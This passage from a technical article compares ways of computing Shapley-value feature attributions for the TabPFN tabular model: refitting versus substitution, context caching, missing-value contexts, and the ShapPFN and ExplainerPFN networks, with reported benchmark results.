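With many subsets, the threshold is close to $n_{\text{train}}/n_{\text{inf}}+1$. Rundel and colleagues' experiment had 256 training rows and 128 predictions to explain, so the threshold is about 3 substitute rows. With the same training rows but only one prediction, it is about 257. These figures are approximate because the formulas leave out constant factors. Counting each pair of training rows only once would lower them to about 2 and 129.

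The next table gives the number of row pairs per subset for 256 training rows and 100 substitute rows. The counts leave out the single pass over the context that substitution needs.

| Predictions to explain | Refitting | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,792 | 25,600 |
| 3 | 66,304 | 76,800 |
| 128 | 98,304 | 3,276,800 |

Rundel and colleagues conclude that refitting takes less computation than substitution if there are about as many predictions to explain as training rows and at least two substitute rows. These conditions fit a researcher who explains a whole test set. A lender that explains each rejection as it happens has only one prediction to explain at a time, so substitution will usually take less computation.

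### A comparison with refitting as the standard

To compare accuracy, Rundel and colleagues used three data sets, each with six numerical features and a yes-or-no label. They drew 256 training rows and 128 rows to explain from each data set, and repeated the experiment 25 times. They tried refitting with 6 to 1,600 sampled subsets, and substitution with 6 to 160 subsets and 1 to 25 substitute rows. They measured error by summing the absolute differences between the six estimated shares and their reference values, then averaging over the explained rows.

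For the same number of row pairs, refitting almost always had a lower error than substitution. Its error also settled at a lower level and varied less between repetitions. The exception was the data set chscase_census6, where substitution sometimes did better when the budget was very small. Rundel and colleagues suggest this may be because substitution takes so little computation with only a few rows.

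The choice of reference values favoured refitting, however. Rundel and colleagues compare both methods with "exactly computed Shapley values", which they define as requiring a retrained model for every subset. They describe substitution as an approximation to that retraining. Even with every subset and unlimited substitute rows, substitution would converge to the marginal shares, so its error would not reach zero unless those shares happened to match the retrained values. Refitting would have the same problem if the marginal shares were the reference.

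The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that refitting is an efficient way to get TabPFN's retraining shares. With six features, sampling is unnecessary, because the original forward pass and 62 more cover every subset except the empty one. The experiment did not test a table with dozens of features, which is the hard case for sampling.

### Storing the context

The formula for the compute that substitution needs assumes that all the filled-in rows fit into one forward pass. Rundel and colleagues point out that the rows rarely fit on ordinary hardware, so the network has to process the context again for each batch. This made substitution slower than the formula suggests.

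Newer versions of TabPFN have removed much of that disadvantage. The network processes the training rows without using the new rows, so its intermediate results for the training rows are the same whatever it has to predict. The software can compute these once and store them. Earlier versions could do this too, but the stored results took up too much memory for large tables. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3 needs about 7 gigabytes for a million rows, and storing the results makes Shapley calculations on large data sets more than 120 times faster. With 200,000 training rows and 500 features, explaining one prediction takes 1.08 seconds.

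Refitting can't use one stored context for every subset, because deleting a column changes the intermediate results for every training row. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds to process a million training rows on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres, so refitting on 1,000 subsets would take about 30 hours. Substitution needs those 107 seconds only once. With the context stored, each new row takes at most 3 milliseconds, so explaining a prediction with 1,000 subsets and 100 background rows would take about five minutes. Refitting would take less total time only after about 350 explanations, or more if new rows take less than 3 milliseconds.

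Software now makes both approaches easy to use. The open-source Shapley value library shapiq includes Rundel and colleagues' method, and Prior Labs offers the method through its own package. The shapiq tutorial *Explaining TabPFN* describes refitting as "both faithful to the model and inexpensive", but the amount of computation depends on the number of rows and predictions, as the calculations above show.

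The claim about faithfulness depends on whether "the model" means the network alone or the network together with its training table. The network's parameters are the same in every pass, but the function that gave our applicant a score of 0.70 consists of those parameters and the full training table. In the two-feature example where the label always equals feature 1, suppose TabPFN learns this exactly from the full table. Refitting then gives shares of 0.3 and 0.2, as any optimal retraining would, although changing feature 2 in the input has no effect on the prediction. An auditor would need the marginal shares of 0.5 and 0, which still require substitution.

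### Explaining other models with TabPFN

TabPFN can also help explain other kinds of model, from linear regressions to tree ensembles. Olsen and Christensen use it to estimate the conditional rule by refitting it to the model's outputs for each subset of features. They put the training rows in TabPFN's context, keeping only the known features and replacing the labels with the model's predictions. TabPFN then predicts the model's average output for someone with the applicant's known values.

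Their simulation had eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the correlation fell with distance. The label was a sum of cosines of the features and products of certain pairs, plus noise. They fitted a smooth additive model with interactions to 1,000 rows, then compared the estimated shares for another 250 rows with the true shares.

Among the methods that use regression, TabPFN was the most accurate. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, it also beat the conditional trees and the variational autoencoder. The methods that correctly assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were more accurate than TabPFN. By default, TabPFN averages eight forward passes over slightly altered versions of the table. Using a single pass made no meaningful difference to accuracy and cut total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

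For real data, Olsen and Christensen reused the five data sets from Olsen and colleagues' comparison, the four described earlier and a version of Abalone with an eighth, categorical feature. The table compares TabPFN's best $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ score when using a separate context for each subset with the best score from another method. Lower scores are better.

| Data | Fitted model | TabPFN | Best other method |
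|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | projection pursuit | 1.135 in 2 minutes | projection pursuit, 1.169 in 2 minutes |
| Abalone, 8 features | projection pursuit | 1.142 in 4 minutes | autoencoder, 1.180 in 12 hours |
| Diabetes, 10 features | linear | 0.125 in 12 minutes | linear regression, 0.126 in 2 seconds |
| Wine, 11 features | random forest | 0.129 in 29 minutes | random forest, 0.071 in 9 hours |
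| Adult, 14 features | CatBoost | 0.029 in 11 hours | CatBoost, 0.026 in 35 days |

The gap between 4 minutes and 12 hours on the larger Abalone table overstates TabPFN's speed advantage. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor, while the other methods were timed on an ordinary processor, so part of the difference comes from the hardware. The autoencoder was also unusually slow. Projection pursuit regression scored 1.185 on the same data, almost as good as the autoencoder, and took three and a half minutes without a graphics processor. It had the advantage of sharing the fitted model's form, but an analyst usually knows that form and can make the same choice.

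TabPFN did worse on the two tree-based models. Olsen and Christensen attribute this to the jumps in those models' predictions, which a smooth regression fits poorly. They found the same weakness when they replaced the model in the simulation with a random forest. On Adult, TabPFN lost little accuracy and saved a lot of time. They call TabPFN slightly worse than the tree-based methods on Wine, which seems too generous. Most versions scored between 0.142 and 0.145, hardly better than the 0.145 from assuming independence. Even the best score, 0.129, was 0.058 worse than the random forest's, so TabPFN's values typically miss the conditional average by at least 0.24 quality points, apart from sampling error.

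The version of TabPFN that got that best score on Wine had also been trained on real tables, possibly including this one. Olsen and Christensen expect any overlap to have little effect, because the earlier training would have been to predict the wines' quality ratings, not the outputs of their random forest.

### Blank columns that the context never shows

Since TabPFN accepts missing values, it seems even simpler to give it the complete training table once and leave the applicant's missing features blank. The context would then be the same for every subset, with no columns to delete. Olsen and Christensen tested this too. They also tried contexts made of copies of training rows, with the features outside each subset left blank. One version used a single context for all subsets, and another used a separate context for each subset size.

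The following scores are for TabPFN 2.5, the newest version in their study.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns deleted for each subset | 1.137 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| Blanks only in the rows to predict | 6.501 | 0.449 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Blanks also in the context, one context per subset size | 1.163 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.032 |
| Assuming independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |

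(The 0.032 comes from a single forward pass, while the other TabPFN scores average eight.)

TabPFN did worse than assuming independence on three of the four data sets when only the rows to predict had blanks. Olsen and Christensen think its artificial training tables contained too few cases in which a whole column was missing. The context rows had no blanks, so they couldn't make up for this. If every past applicant has a recorded debt, the table doesn't show how to predict repayment when debt is unknown, and the network has to rely on what it learned about blanks during its original training.

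Adding blanks to the context supplies those examples and greatly improves the scores, but it uses up rows quickly. Olsen and Christensen limited each context to 50,000 rows, the most that TabPFN 2.5 accepted by default. A single context for all subsets then has room for 397 rows per subset with seven features, but only three with 14. Using a separate context for each subset size gave more examples of each pattern and better results. The large contexts also made the method slow. It took more than ten hours on Diabetes, compared with 14 minutes for deleting columns, which uses only the original table's 332 training rows.

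With 14 features, a million-row context would provide about 61 rows per subset. Olsen and Christensen expect larger contexts to help but to slow down predictions. They also suggest training TabPFN further on artificial tables with whole columns missing, which would be needed only once. If that worked, the software could store a single context and use it for every subset.

### Networks that return the shares themselves

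Two recent networks explain a new prediction without evaluating subsets of features. Both build on TabPFN, but they learn to reproduce different things.

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, introduce ShapPFN, which predicts and explains in one forward pass. Its prediction is the sum of a base value and one number $\phi_j(x)$ for each feature, so these numbers automatically have the correct total. This alone doesn't make them Shapley values, because each $\phi_j(x)$ may depend on all the features, and the same total can be divided in many ways.

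An additional term in the training objective determines the division. For a random subset $S$, the training software fills the missing features with values from $K$ random rows and averages the network's own predictions, as under the marginal rule. It then penalises the squared difference

$$\Bigl(\text{base}+\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j(x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)\Bigr)^2,$$

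using the same weights as KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for every prediction, while ShapPFN's parameters learn to give the solution for new tables as well.

Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's shares with KernelSHAP's for 50 predictions in each of 14 data sets. On average, ShapPFN's shares accounted for 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's ($R^2=0.963$). Shares from an otherwise identical network trained without the extra term accounted for only 18%, even though they also had the correct total. KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds per data set, and ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. ShapPFN was typically 1,364 times faster, but the speed-up ranged from 88 to about 50,000 times.

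Eight of the 14 data sets were also used to choose the training settings, but the agreement was just as close on the other six, with an $R^2$ between 0.956 and 0.980. It is less clear how well the method works on wide tables, because its training tables had only two to five features. The comparison also included no table with more than 11 columns, because KernelSHAP is slow.

ShapPFN can explain only its own predictions, so anyone who wants these explanations has to use it as the predictive model. Across a larger set of benchmarks, its average AUC was 0.848, the same as a small version of TabPFN trained on the same data without the explanation objective. A random forest reached 0.851 and TabPFN's second version 0.872. A lender that switched from TabPFN's second version to ShapPFN would lose some accuracy but get explanations in a fraction of a second.

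*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates SHAP values for people who can't run the model and have only a table of cases and the model's prediction for each, such as a regulator with a list of loan decisions. To create training examples, Fonseca and Stoyanovich generate an artificial table from a random network of causes and effects, fit a small neural network to it, and compute that network's SHAP values. ExplainerPFN learns to predict these values from the table and the neural network's predictions.

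This information can't determine the answer. When two features agree in every row, as in the earlier example, the marginal shares can be 0.5 and 0 or 0 and 0.5, depending on which feature the model uses. A network trained on equal numbers of both kinds of model should learn to output 0.25 and 0.25, which is the correct average but wrong for every individual model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and say their method is meant to be true to the data. They define the shares with the conditional rule, but they calculate the training targets with SHAP, whose software uses the marginal rule by default, so the targets may not fully fit that description.

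Across 11 data sets, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the exact SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.443. An ordinary TabPFN regression, given ten of the forest's real explanations as examples, did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the data sets and worse on four. ExplainerPFN tended to get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and its estimates became less reliable as the number of features grew. On health insurance data from Alabama, with only four features, the correlation was 0.32 and ExplainerPFN greatly overstated the effect of age.

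If a few real explanations are available, learning from them may be the better option, but it takes more than two. Fonseca and Stoyanovich say two can be enough, yet in their random forest test, no method that learned from two explanations had a correlation above 0.42 on any data set.

### Limits on rows, features and kinds of model

The first version of TabPFN could handle about 1,000 training rows and 100 features. The latest can handle up to a million rows and 6,000 features, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Refitting many times on a table that large is slow, because beyond about 128,000 rows the time per pass grows with the square of the number of rows. Tuned conventional neural networks also predict better on the largest tables in one of Prior Labs' benchmarks, so TabPFN's refits may be further from optimal retraining on such data.

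The number of subsets still doubles with every added feature. In Olsen and Christensen's test on Diabetes, a single forward pass for each of the 1,022 subsets took about four minutes in total, or a quarter of a second per subset. At that speed, 20 features would take about three days and 30 features about eight years. This is much faster than a minute per training run, but it allows only about eight more features in the same time. With 30 features, one would have to sample subsets, and KernelSHAP with 2,000 refits would take about eight minutes.

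Refitting in a forward pass also works only when TabPFN itself makes the predictions. Prior Labs offers to convert TabPFN into a small neural network or tree ensemble for a particular data set, which runs quickly on an ordinary processor. If a lender uses the converted model, refitting TabPFN explains TabPFN's score for the applicant, which may differ from the score the lender acted on. Computing retraining shares for the converted model would require repeating the conversion for every subset of features.

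Large, conventionally trained networks have no comparable shortcut. An image classifier's parameters contain what it learned from its training photographs, and deleting part of the input at prediction time doesn't remove that information. Rundel and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other models that learn from context. One candidate would be a language model that classifies applicants from examples in its prompt, since debt could be deleted from every example. But the model's parameters would still contain what it learned about debt and repayment from its training text, so deleting debt from the examples would refit only what the model learned from the prompt.
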